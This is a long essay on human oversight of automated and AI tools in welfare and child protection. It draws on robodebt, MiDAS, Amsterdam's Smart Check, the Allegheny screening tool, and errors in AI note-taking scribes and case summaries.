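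Australia's robodebt scheme sent debt notices to 526,000 people, by Information Age's count. Reuters (2025) reports that a royal commission found it had caused multiple suicides. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. But a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the debts, because it was correct even though the method was wrong. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, yet the government kept the scheme going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, according to The New Daily (2026).

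In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a model to score applications for risk, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly, and that the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Officials could ask parents for documents but had little room to make the consequences proportionate. Until October 2019, the administration could reclaim a whole year's allowance if a parent failed to prove a small part of the childcare costs, and the country's highest administrative court had supported that reading of the law.

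Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model accounts for only part of this, because investigators also pursued whole groups of parents whose childcare agency was under suspicion. Better explanations might have helped officials clear some families sooner, but the all-or-nothing repayment rule would have remained.

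In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared claims with employers' records. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer in time, MiDAS could find her guilty of fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. When the system decided alone, staff did not see the finding before the notice went out. In other cases, an employee took some part in the finding. According to the Pulitzer Center, 40,000 people were falsely accused.

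### Does imperfect review beat none?

One reply to Green is that a reviewer who catches some errors is better than no reviewer, and MiDAS offers some support for this. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that the state had re-examined the system's fraud findings. It found that 85 per cent were wrong in the 40,195 cases MiDAS had decided alone, compared with 44 per cent in the 22,589 cases with some human involvement. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so we cannot tell how much of the gap was due to the staff. Even so, an error rate of 44 per cent means that human involvement did not make the system safe.

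Green objects that agencies adopt faulty tools because they expect people to review the decisions. He does not want agencies to remove the reviewers and let those tools run alone. Suppose a tool would wrongly stop 100 payments a month and reviewers catch 30 of those errors, so 70 households still lose their money. If officers working without the tool would have made 40 such errors, the review is worth having but the tool still does harm. If they would have made 90, the reviewed tool is an improvement. An agency cannot tell which is true until it has measured its officers' mistakes as well as the tool's.

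Green makes people the default in uncertain cases, but his test gives agencies no comparable reason to examine their existing practice. Staff could go on making poor unaided decisions for years while a useful tool awaited approval. Small agencies would also struggle to run the experiments. A county with six screeners may not have enough cases to show whether a tool helps them, and a larger county's results may not apply there because, according to research Green cites, practitioners' responses depend on local details.

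These are reasons to match the test to the tool's risks and to examine existing practice at the same time, but not to treat a reviewer as a safeguard without checking which errors she catches.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran much of the comparison that Green recommends. Its Smart Check model was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which a caseworker picks out those that need investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, so the city wanted to run fewer investigations and have a higher proportion of them uncover a real problem.

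Amsterdam's Smart Check scored each application using 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation.

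The team first ran the Smart Check model on recent applications, and investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

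To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. If a past case had warranted investigation, the team gave it less weight when it involved a non-Western national and more when it involved a Western national. It did the reverse for cases that had not warranted investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

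In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. It had planned for human review in some detail. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, and if it did, another investigated it. A third employee, from the income department, made the final decision. Staff received training, and written instructions warned them not to trust the model too much.

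The model flagged more applications than the city had intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding those that warranted investigation. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, while caseworkers' ordinary screening flagged only about 7 per cent of people. That could explain the extra flags, but not why the bias reversed.

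In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The three layers of staff could protect an individual applicant from a wrong refusal, but none would have noticed from single files that women were being flagged too often. The city found the pattern by adding up results across groups.

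Public approval played a much smaller part. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, such as age. In March 2022, it asked the city to abandon the pilot, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Under Green's proposal, they or the public could have refused permission at that point.

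The city then went back to having caseworkers screen applications. This spared applicants the tool's errors but did not correct those of the caseworkers, whose screening the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, though it did not look like one. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

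In Britain, too, ministers shut down or dropped at least half a dozen welfare AI prototypes (Booth, 2025, *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'*). Officials acknowledged that it was hard to make such systems scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested.

### Where AI enters a case

An agency that adopts a tool still has to choose where in a case to use it. At each stage, the agency can work without AI or use it only for drafting, as a second opinion, or to filter the cases that people see.

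| Step | No AI | Drafting only | Second opinion | First filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | An officer reads every claim or report | AI transcribes the call and lists earlier contacts | The screener forms a view and then sees a score | Only flagged cases go to an investigator |
| Assessment | The practitioner interviews the person and writes the assessment | A scribe drafts the write-up | AI suggests needs or risks that the practitioner may have missed | AI chooses who gets a full assessment |
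| Decision | An officer decides and gives reasons | AI turns the officer's reasons into a letter | AI compares the proposed decision with similar cases | AI approves clear cases and leaves the rest to officers |
| Appeal | A new officer hears the person and examines the evidence | AI puts the papers in date order | AI points to evidence that the first decision did not mention | AI chooses which appeals get a hearing |

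Drafting is the easiest use of AI to defend, as long as the practitioner supplies the conclusions. But if an officer types only "refuse" and the software writes the reasons, the explanation she sends the claimant may have played no part in her decision. Councils differ on what they let AI scribes write, and an agency needs to specify which parts of a document a person must write.

A score is most useful as a second opinion, after the screener has formed her own view. A screener who has heard a worrying call, for example, may learn from the score that the family has a long history with the agency. But after seeing hundreds of reasonable scores, she may stop forming her own view before she looks. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance later made them worse at noticing even obvious mistakes.

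The four steps also differ in how easily someone can correct a mistake. At intake, an unnecessary flag can lead to a distressing investigation, but an officer may later clear the person before she loses any money. A mistake at the decision step may do immediate harm, so an agency might let software approve straightforward claims but require an officer to make every refusal. A wrong approval can still leave the claimant with a debt, so automatic approval works best when the facts are simple and the agency can verify them.

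The case for using AI beyond sorting papers is weakest in appeals. A person who appeals is asking for an independent review, and an officer who consults the same score may repeat the original error. There are far fewer appeals than claims, so AI would save little time. Appeals are also one of the few ways an agency learns about a tool's mistakes from the people harmed by them, and using AI to screen out some appeals would lose part of that information.

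### The cases a filter leaves out

When a system selects which cases people review, the reviewers see the cases it flagged wrongly but not the ones it missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 benefit claims, the system flagged 16 of the 20 fraudulent claims and 98 honest ones. Officers who investigate all 114 flagged claims can discover the 98 false positives, but the four missed frauds are among the 886 claims that no one investigates. If the agency checked 100 of those at random, it would miss all four frauds about six times in ten.

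In child protection, a missed case may leave a child in danger. Unlike a wrongly investigated parent, a small child usually cannot complain when software closes their report. Allegheny avoids the most extreme form of this problem because a screener hears every call, whatever the score. If the county used low scores to close reports automatically, nobody would be able to disagree with the score before a report was closed.

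The way staff chose past cases for investigation can also distort a model trained on them. Smart Check's training data contained only applications that someone had already chosen to investigate, so it had no examples of problems that caseworkers had failed to suspect. During the pilot, staff processed unflagged applications as usual and could still refer them for investigation if they noticed a problem. Accounts differ on whether the city kept a parallel check. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Without a parallel check or a random sample of unflagged cases, an agency can find out how many of its flags were wrong but not how many problems it missed.

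Improving a filter's accuracy doesn't settle who gets through when places are scarce. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, study systems that rank people and select only those at the top. They compare two groups whose average risk scores differ and calculate D, the higher-scoring group's chance of selection divided by the other group's chance. When the cut-off is very high, they find that

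D ∝ exp(t · ρ · Δ)

Here t is the cut-off score, which rises as places become scarcer, and Δ is the difference between the groups' average risks. ρ measures how accurately the score ranks people by risk, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Because the formula multiplies these three terms inside an exponential, a more accurate ranking widens the disparity most when places are scarce.

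For example, suppose the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart and the cut-off is two standard deviations above the lower group's average. With a perfect ranking, 6.7 per cent of the higher-scoring group are selected, which is 2.9 times the lower-scoring group's rate of 2.3 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, the higher-scoring group's rate falls to 4.0 per cent because the noisier score reflects only part of their higher risk. That is 1.8 times the lower-scoring group's rate, which does not change.

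Moon and colleagues also tested the idea on notes about 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency. A language model judged whether each note showed progress towards the family's goals, and families with less progress received higher scores. In a simulation that selected about the top 5 per cent, 9.1 per cent of families served by inner-city teams qualified, against 3.2 per cent of those served by outer teams. When the researchers added random noise to the scores, the disparity shrank.

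A wider gap can be fair if the inner-city families need more help, because a precise ranking gives more of it to them. But if the score partly reflects how different teams write their notes, greater precision can turn a small difference in note-taking into a large difference in who gets help. Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies could give equal priority to everyone in a broad band of scores and use a lottery when there are too few places. This would be easier to defend for places on a family support programme than for urgent reports of abuse, where a lottery could send an investigator to the child in less danger.

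What the filter selects people for also matters. Since July 2025, Amsterdam has used a tool that picks out requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, and a member of staff makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. A resident whom the tool overlooks could still miss out on relief if staff treat the absence of a recommendation as a reason to refuse, so staff should review those requests properly too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a search would also miss people, but it would not take away anyone's existing benefits.

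## Gathering information directly from the people concerned

Many practitioners will not decide from records alone, even detailed ones. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes the notes at a child welfare agency in a large Canadian city, where caseworkers record their discussions with colleagues and outside professionals, the services a family has received and their own observations of the family. These notes hold far more detail than the data fields used to calculate a risk score, but they give the caseworker's view of a particular day, and the family might have described that day differently.

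Families who depend on public services also leave more records. A mother treated at a publicly funded drug clinic may appear in a county database, while one who pays for private treatment usually doesn't. Families often have no chance to correct the agency's records about them. In the American county studied in *Better Together* (2025), when the agency screens out a report about a family, some families get a voluntary service or a visit from the police. The rest hear nothing and often never learn that anyone reported them, so a false report can stay on file unanswered.

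On a visit, a social worker can see whether there is food in the kitchen and whom a frightened toddler runs to. She can also repeat a question after the husband has left the room. Carey and Singh, in *The problem of AI use in social work with children and families*, quote a practitioner who said that social work "involves all your body and senses". The remark comes from research by Rothera and Macdonald, who also heard about a social worker with dyslexia who began using AI tools on visits. A child told the social worker that the visit was better because they had "really looked at me", and the social worker realised that note-taking had been getting in the way. This is one story, told by a focus group participant, but it suggests that an AI note-taking tool can improve direct contact if the practitioner watches and listens instead of writing.

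### What Allegheny's screeners learn by telephone

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of practitioners using such information. The researchers spent about 37.5 hours over two visits to Allegheny County's hotline office, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the county's risk score, and two supervisors make 14 decisions. The interviews that followed averaged about 47 minutes.

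The screeners do not visit families. Much of what they knew beyond the records came from talking by telephone with callers and other people connected to a case, and it could change how they read a score. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the records of a child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff found no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff sent the case for investigation.

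The score uses the records of people named in a report regardless of how close they are to the child. One screener imagined a father who had not seen his 15-year-old son since the boy was three. The father's history could still raise the score, and a screener would not know to discount it unless somebody had told her about the separation. Since 2018, the tool has also used the broad category of an allegation, such as neglect or a caregiver's substance abuse, but still not the details the caller gives.

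Screeners also considered why someone was calling. Past reports raise the score, so a parent in a custody dispute can push it up by repeatedly reporting the other parent. Screeners called these "retaliation reports". Kawakami and colleagues saw a few cases in which screeners attributed a high score to such reports or to cultural misunderstandings by the caller.

These observations show that screeners use information the model lacks, but not that they use it well, because Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the families to see whether the screeners had been right. A father who reports his former wife out of spite may still be describing something that happened.

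*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that a hotline call often contains too little information to establish whether a child is at risk, which is why many agencies gave hotline staff access to other databases. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Allegheny County introduced the score to help when the call was inconclusive or incomplete. If an anonymous neighbour makes a vague report, the screener may learn more from the family's history than from a longer call.

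### Whether saved time goes into contact

Newer British studies look mainly at generative AI, which practitioners often hope will give them more time with people. An NHS social worker told Rothera and Macdonald that generative AI had cut the time she spent on notes by 30 to 50 per cent, leaving more for direct work. Rothera and Macdonald caution that, outside small local evaluations, nobody has tested claims that staff spend the saved time with the people they serve. Carey and Singh describe interviews with 39 social workers, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2026, in which many valued the time transcription tools saved but disagreed about how reliable the tools were.

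Iriss, a Scottish charity that supports social services, describes three workshops with 16 justice social workers, who assess and supervise people who have committed offences. The participants assessed one fictional case with Scotland's standard risk framework and then tried ChatGPT on a second. They liked how quickly it sorted large amounts of material, and some found that it challenged their assumptions. Because the cases were fictional, the workshops could not show whether practitioners would use the time they saved to visit the people they assess.

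In CELCIS's *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice* (2026), Beth Weaver, a professor of social work who discussed the same research, suggested that practitioners could spend the time saved on "professional curiosity", meaning seeking out answers and engaging more with people. A manager can check whether they do by comparing the number and length of visits before and after staff start using a tool. If paperwork falls by five hours a week but extra cases take up that time, families will see no more of their social worker than before.

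### Duties to see and hear the person

The law sometimes requires direct contact. Section 47 of the Children Act 1989 applies when an English council has reasonable cause to suspect that a child in its area is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The council must make the enquiries it needs to decide whether to act. It must also take reasonably practicable steps to get access to the child, unless it is satisfied that it already has enough information about the child. If someone refuses access or conceals where the child is, the council must apply for a court order unless it is satisfied that it can safeguard the child without one.

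A later amendment requires the council to find out the child's wishes and feelings about the action it may take, as far as is practicable and consistent with the child's welfare. The council must give these due consideration, taking into account the child's age and understanding.

The exception for "sufficient information" matters for AI summaries because a busy team might argue that a full summary of a long file is enough. The Act does not mention such summaries. But a summary of past contacts contains no new information about how the child is today, so a council that relied on one would struggle to explain why it was satisfied that it had enough information. A paediatrician's report of an examination that morning would be a much stronger reason for using the exception.

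The section 47 duty also begins only once the council has reasonable cause to suspect harm, which better summaries cannot change. If the intake team concludes from a low score that there is nothing to suspect, the duty to seek access to the child never arises.

When a council assesses an adult's needs, the Care Act 2014 requires it to involve the adult, any carer and anyone else the adult asks it to involve. If the adult would have substantial difficulty taking part and has no suitable friend or relative to help, the council must arrange an independent advocate. The Act does not require a home visit, and councils carry out some assessments by telephone. A man with early dementia may tell a telephone assessor that he cooks for himself every day when he doesn't, and the assessor may not find this out without visiting and looking in his fridge.

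American rules vary by state and programme. Pennsylvania law requires a county investigating suspected child abuse to see the child immediately or within 24 hours, depending on the danger. Federal rules require an interview for food assistance, but it can usually take place by telephone.

### What reviews of child deaths found

Reviews of child deaths help explain why these duties exist. Victoria Climbié was eight when she died in London in February 2000, after months of torture by her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner. Lord Laming's public inquiry found that the social worker responsible for her in Haringey had met her four times in about seven months, for less than 30 minutes in total. Earlier, officials had accepted a hospital consultant's diagnosis of scabies as an explanation for marks on her body and ended her police protection. Laming recommended that no council close a case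 of alleged deliberate harm until someone had spoken to the child alone, spoken to the carers and visited the home.

Daniel Pelka was four when his mother and her partner killed him in Coventry in 2012. Staff at his school had seen him take food from bins. Professionals accepted his mother's claim that he had a medical problem. The serious case review, published in 2013, found no record of any professional talking to Daniel about his life at home.

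Ofsted, the schools and children's services inspectorate, found the same failing more widely when it examined 67 serious case reviews in 2010. In many of them, practitioners had not seen the child often enough or had not asked for the child's views. Some parents had kept professionals away from their children, and agencies had not listened to other adults who tried to speak for the child.

Star Hobson's death in 2020 shows the danger of discounting a report because of who made it. Relatives and family friends of the 16-month-old had repeatedly raised concerns with the authorities in Bradford. Her mother and her mother's partner said the reports were malicious, and a national review in 2022 found that professionals had given this explanation too much weight. Allegheny's screeners may often be right when they judge a report to be retaliatory, but they need evidence beyond the accused parent's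 account.

Seeing a child does not always reveal abuse. When a social worker visited Peter Connelly, a toddler in Haringey, four days before he died in 2007, chocolate smeared on his face hid his bruises. Because reviews concentrate on cases that ended in death or serious harm, they are better evidence of how failures happen than of how common they are. They cannot show how often a social worker relied on a second-hand account and was right.

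### A referral, step by step

In this invented example, a teacher rings an English council about Maya, who is six. Maya has come to school hungry three times in a fortnight and says she puts her four-year-old brother to bed. The council's software gives the family a risk score of 17 out of 20. An AI summary of the file describes a household with a history of domestic violence and four previous referrals.

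The social worker first opens and lists the records behind each statement in the summary: a conviction for assault, the four referrals and a doctor's letter about the mother's depression. The software does not show which records produced the score of 17, so she lists those it could have used and notes that she can't tell which of them affected it.

Next the social worker marks what is old, second-hand or missing. The father's conviction is nine years old, but his history of violence matters if he still comes to the house, so she marks the conviction as old and adds a question about where he is now. An Allegheny worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) dismissed a record of about that age, saying that someone who was in prison ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", but that would be too hasty here.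 Three of the referrals came from the father's sister during a custody dispute, and nobody visited after any of them. The file contains nothing that Maya herself has said.

She then decides whom to see or call, starting with people who may be able to fill the gaps that could change the decision. She rings the teacher back and asks for Maya's exact words. The teacher remembers that Maya also mentioned "Dean", who goes out at night. The file doesn't mention Dean. The social worker and her manager now have reasonable cause to suspect significant harm, so section 47 applies. The social worker arranges to see the children that day and plans to speak to Maya away from home, because a child may not talk freely about an adult listening from the next room.

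Finally, she records what each contact changed.

| What the file held | Weakness | Whom she contacted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father's conviction for assault | Nine years old | The mother and the grandmother, separately | Both say he has not seen the children for three years |
| Three referrals from the father's sister | Second-hand, and made during a dispute | The sister | She admits exaggerating, but says she once found the children alone |
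| A letter about the mother's depression | Two years old | The mother and, with her consent, her doctor | She is still in treatment and coping well |
| Nothing about Dean | Missing | The mother and Dean | He is her new partner and is in charge while she works nights |
| Nothing from Maya | Missing | Maya, alone at school | She says that Dean goes out and she gives her brother cereal for supper |

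Maya's family needed a visit, as expected with a score of 17, but the reason for concern has changed. A plan based on the summary would have focused on protecting the children from a man who no longer sees them, while the social worker's plan deals with who looks after them at night. The sister's referrals were partly true, which the social worker would have missed if she had dismissed them all as part of the custody dispute.

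Her note gives the date and source of each new fact and separates what she saw from what people told her. It also lists what she still doesn't know, including whether Dean has a police record. Anyone who summarises the file next year, with or without AI, will be able to tell the mother's account from Maya's. If a contact had changed nothing, she would have recorded that too. Over many cases, such notes would help the council learn which calls and visits are worth making.

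### What contact costs, and when records are enough

An agency cannot visit everyone. Allegheny's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency*. Spending another 20 minutes on the telephone for each one would take 5,000 staff hours, or roughly three full-time jobs. A three-hour visit for each, including travel, would take 45,000 hours, or more than 25 jobs. These times are assumptions, but they show why a screener should usually try a telephone call first, and why an agency needs to save visits for cases where seeing the person could change the decision.

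Visits also do harm. *Sibyl* (2021) notes that a false positive in child welfare screening can cause a family long-term distress and damage the parents' finances, careers and social lives. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), one of the county's aims for the Allegheny tool was to reduce intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely. A records check benefits a family when it spares them an unnecessary investigation. Telephone calls can be intrusive too, particularly when an official rings someone's employer or neighbours and makes them suspicious. Ringing back the teacher who made the report does less damage, because she already knows about the concern.

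Families may find a visit easier to accept if it isn't prompted by suspicion. *Collaborative extended home-visits as a key to facilitating early support* describes a Swedish programme in which a nurse and a social worker offer joint home visits to all families. Before the programme, social workers came along only if the nurse had already found a problem. In focus groups, nurses, social workers and managers said the joint visits helped them detect needs earlier. These are the views of staff who ran the programme, and a voluntary visit is very different from an investigation that could lead to a child's removal.

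The visitor's own bias is harder to deal with. A Scottish justice social worker in the Iriss workshops warned that knowing a case very well can make you "too narrow in your view". An Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that when a caller described a dirty house, she could not always tell whether she was judging the risk or the family's way of life. She gave the score a little more weight in such cases because she thought it might correct for her bias. But the score may also be biased, so a score that matches her judgment is weak evidence that she is right.

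Direct contact does not guarantee a fair judgement, but a practitioner can make her bias easier to detect. If she records what she saw ("dishes in the sink, food in the fridge, both children dressed") rather than only her opinion ("chaotic home"), a colleague has something to question. She can also ask what would show that her first impression was wrong, and then look for it. For a serious decision, a second practitioner can speak to the family or at least go through the notes with her.

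A records check is enough when the question is factual, the record is current and reliable, and nobody disputes it. It can also be enough when the decision helps the person and the agency can easily correct a mistake, as when it approves a small grant for someone who qualifies according to the records. A second report about the same incident may not need another visit if a social worker saw the child the day before and the caller has nothing new to add.

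A reviewer needs to contact the person concerned when the decision would go against them, when the record is disputed, or when safety depends on who is in the home now. A benefits officer can confirm a claimant's date of birth from government records without ringing her. But if a data match suggests that she has an undeclared partner, the records may show only that a man has used her address. He could be her brother or her lodger, so the officer should ask her before stopping the payment.

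## Checking AI-written notes and summaries against their sources

A social worker who uses an AI scribe on a visit has to check its draft against what people said before it goes on the file. The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of AI scribes, published on 12 February 2026, looked at how British practitioners do this. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on adult social care law, the study's 39 interviews in 2025 covered 17 councils in England and Scotland. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools. The researchers also interviewed managers who buy or evaluate them, and specialists from industry and universities.

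### Errors in drafts of conversations

A social worker found a false report of suicidal thoughts in an AI-written draft and removed it before the record reached the council's system. Oliver Bruff, a researcher, described the case in a CELCIS webinar, transcribed as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Other drafts misspelt people's names or named the wrong people. Bruff also gave the example of a draft that mentioned the weather or someone's pets when the social worker needed an account of the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. Another social worker called her tool's wording about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

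Bruff pointed to academic research in which such tools worked less well for people with some accents or speech impediments and for people speaking a second language. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* reports a medical study with a similar result. Eleven AI scribes and a group of clinicians produced notes from the same recordings of standardised primary care visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing which were which. The AI notes scored lower for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The scribes were also less consistent than the clinicians when there was background noise or when speakers wore face masks or were not native English speakers. A council that pilots a scribe in quiet offices with fluent speakers may therefore overestimate how well it will work on home visits.

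Ontario's auditor general examined tests of 20 AI scribes that the provincial government had approved for doctors. Each test used two simulated consultations. All 20 products had some problem. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health, according to *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026), a post on the political blog Crooks and Liars. Because these figures are counts of products that made each kind of error at least once, they don't show how often doctors would encounter errors. Provincial officials replied that doctors must review the notes, and that there had been no reports of patient harm involving the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because patients rarely learn that a detail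 is missing from their notes.

Real care conversations seem no easier to summarise accurately. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype that summarised 40 recordings of care workers talking with residents in Austrian nursing homes. Every summary contained something useful for the care record, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant material.

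Nobody knows how often such errors reach British social care records. Bruff said that councils evaluate the tools separately and mostly measure the time they save. The social workers interviewed felt confident that they had caught the AI errors in their own records, but some worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' work. Either the interviewees were unusually careful or some of them were missing errors too.

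Some social workers scanned the AI-written draft for glaring errors for two minutes, then pasted it into the council's system. Others checked it line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. In two minutes, a person can read about 500 words, which may cover the draft but leaves no time to check it against the recording. Such a quick read can only show whether the draft sounds plausible, and a false mention of suicidal thoughts might well sound plausible in a paragraph about someone's low mood.

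### A true fact with the wrong meaning

In 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court, which relies on such reports to decide whether a child needs protection. The young child's parents were facing charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. Later, it presented the same doll as a sign of the parents' strengths, as an example of how they had provided "age-appropriate toys" to support the child's development.

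The state's privacy regulator, OVIC, published its findings in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). The child protection department had told OVIC that the draft's wording was too positive about the adults and understated the danger to the child. For example, the draft referred to violent sexual behaviour as "alleged misconduct". It also contained American spellings, unusually elaborate sentences and some that made no sense.

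The worker said they had checked ChatGPT's text and changed it where necessary. The team manager then reviewed and signed off the report, which went to the court. About a week later, a lawyer for the department read it on the day of another hearing and noticed the odd language and the inadequate risk assessment. The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. According to OVIC, the errors did not change any decision about the child.

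A simple fact check could easily miss the error in the doll passage, which was to treat the doll as evidence of good parenting. The child did have a doll, and a doll is a suitable toy for a young child, so a reviewer who looked for evidence of toys in the file would have found it. The manager could have caught the error by comparing the two passages, which were in the same report. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor whom TechTarget interviewed, describes a milder wrong inference. Her patient said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the AI scribe recorded that the patient was a vegetarian.

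The lawyer noticed the style partly by luck. The department later reviewed a year of cases from the worker's wider unit and identified 100 with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT. The true number could be lower, because people also write overelaborate sentences without help, or higher, because staff who edited ChatGPT's text well could have left no signs. Nearly 900 of the department's employees, or almost 13 per cent, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department could not see what they had typed or what answers they had received, so a manager who suspected a passage would have had no record of the facts behind it.

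OVIC found that the department had broken privacy rules on accuracy and security, and concluded that guidance alone could not manage the risk in child protection. It ordered the department to bar child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools and to block access to them until 5 November 2026. Newer models would probably avoid the crude mistake about the doll, but their remaining errors may be harder to notice because the surrounding text is better.

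### Bias that one summary cannot reveal

A summary can also mislead through its choice of words, even when each sentence is defensible. In 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested whether language models describe men's and women's care needs differently. He took real case notes about 617 adults who received social care and had the models summarise two versions of them, identical except for the person's gender. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries.

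Google's model Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often in summaries about men than in those about women, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*. The summaries about women were more likely to leave out similar needs or describe them in less serious terms. Meta's Llama 3 did not show the same difference, so the choice of model matters, but LSE says it is unclear which models councils are using.

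This difference could affect how much care someone gets. A funding panel may well give more hours of help to a man who is "unable to wash without assistance" than to a woman who "manages her personal care despite some difficulties". The study did not follow cases to a decision, so it doesn't show that any woman received less care. The notes did not cause the difference in wording, because both versions described the same needs.

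A social worker who checks a woman's summary doesn't see what the tool would have written about a man. Parker warns that persistent, low-level gender bias may be harder to spot than content that is plainly wrong. The social worker can still protect the person by replacing general descriptions with specific ones. "She needs someone to help her in and out of the bath, and washes her own face and hands" leaves less room for biased wording than "manages well". To check for gender bias across summaries, a council could repeat Rickman's test on its own tool.

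### Picking out the relevant notes in a long file

Summarizing a file also requires choosing which notes matter. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* tested a language model on this task at the Canadian child welfare agency described earlier. The agency gives most families a service plan with specific activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers wanted to know which case notes showed a family or caseworker working on those activities.

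The researchers ran Llama 3.1 on 6,031 notes from 100 cases. They told the model to summarise each note and then answer yes or no on whether the summary showed progress or work on the activity. One researcher also read and labelled every note, and consulted two colleagues at the agency when the answer was unclear.

The researchers compared the two sets of labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what would happen by chance. If p₀ is the proportion of notes on which they agree and pₑ is the proportion on which chance alone would make them agree, then

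κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In long cases (233 to 387 days), the model and the researcher agreed on 72.7 per cent of notes. But the published error rates imply that the researcher labelled about 61 per cent of notes as relevant and the model about 70 per cent. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 54.4 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.727 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544), or about 0.40. It was 0.60 in short cases (no more than 145 days) and 0.47 in the longest cases (at least 388 days).

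In the long cases, the model flagged 47 per cent of the irrelevant notes (a false positive rate of 0.47) and missed 14.6 per cent of the relevant ones (a false negative rate of 0.146). If a file contained 100 notes, 40 of them relevant to the plan, the model would flag about 34 relevant notes and 28 irrelevant ones. A caseworker who relied on it would read those 62 notes and skip the other 38, including six she needed.

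The figure of 40 relevant notes is an assumption. The study's figures for long cases imply 61, in which case the model would flag about 70 notes, 18 of them wrongly, and miss nine relevant ones.

Some of the errors came from specialist language. One plan called for a woman to use mental health services. According to a later note, a hospital had admitted her on a Form 1, which an Ontario doctor uses to send someone for psychiatric assessment, and she was now staying voluntarily. The note gave the hospital's name only as an acronym, and the model did not connect the acronym or "Form 1" with mental health care. Vague plans led the model to flag too many notes. If a plan called for a family to build up its "support system", the model flagged notes that mentioned any kind of support.

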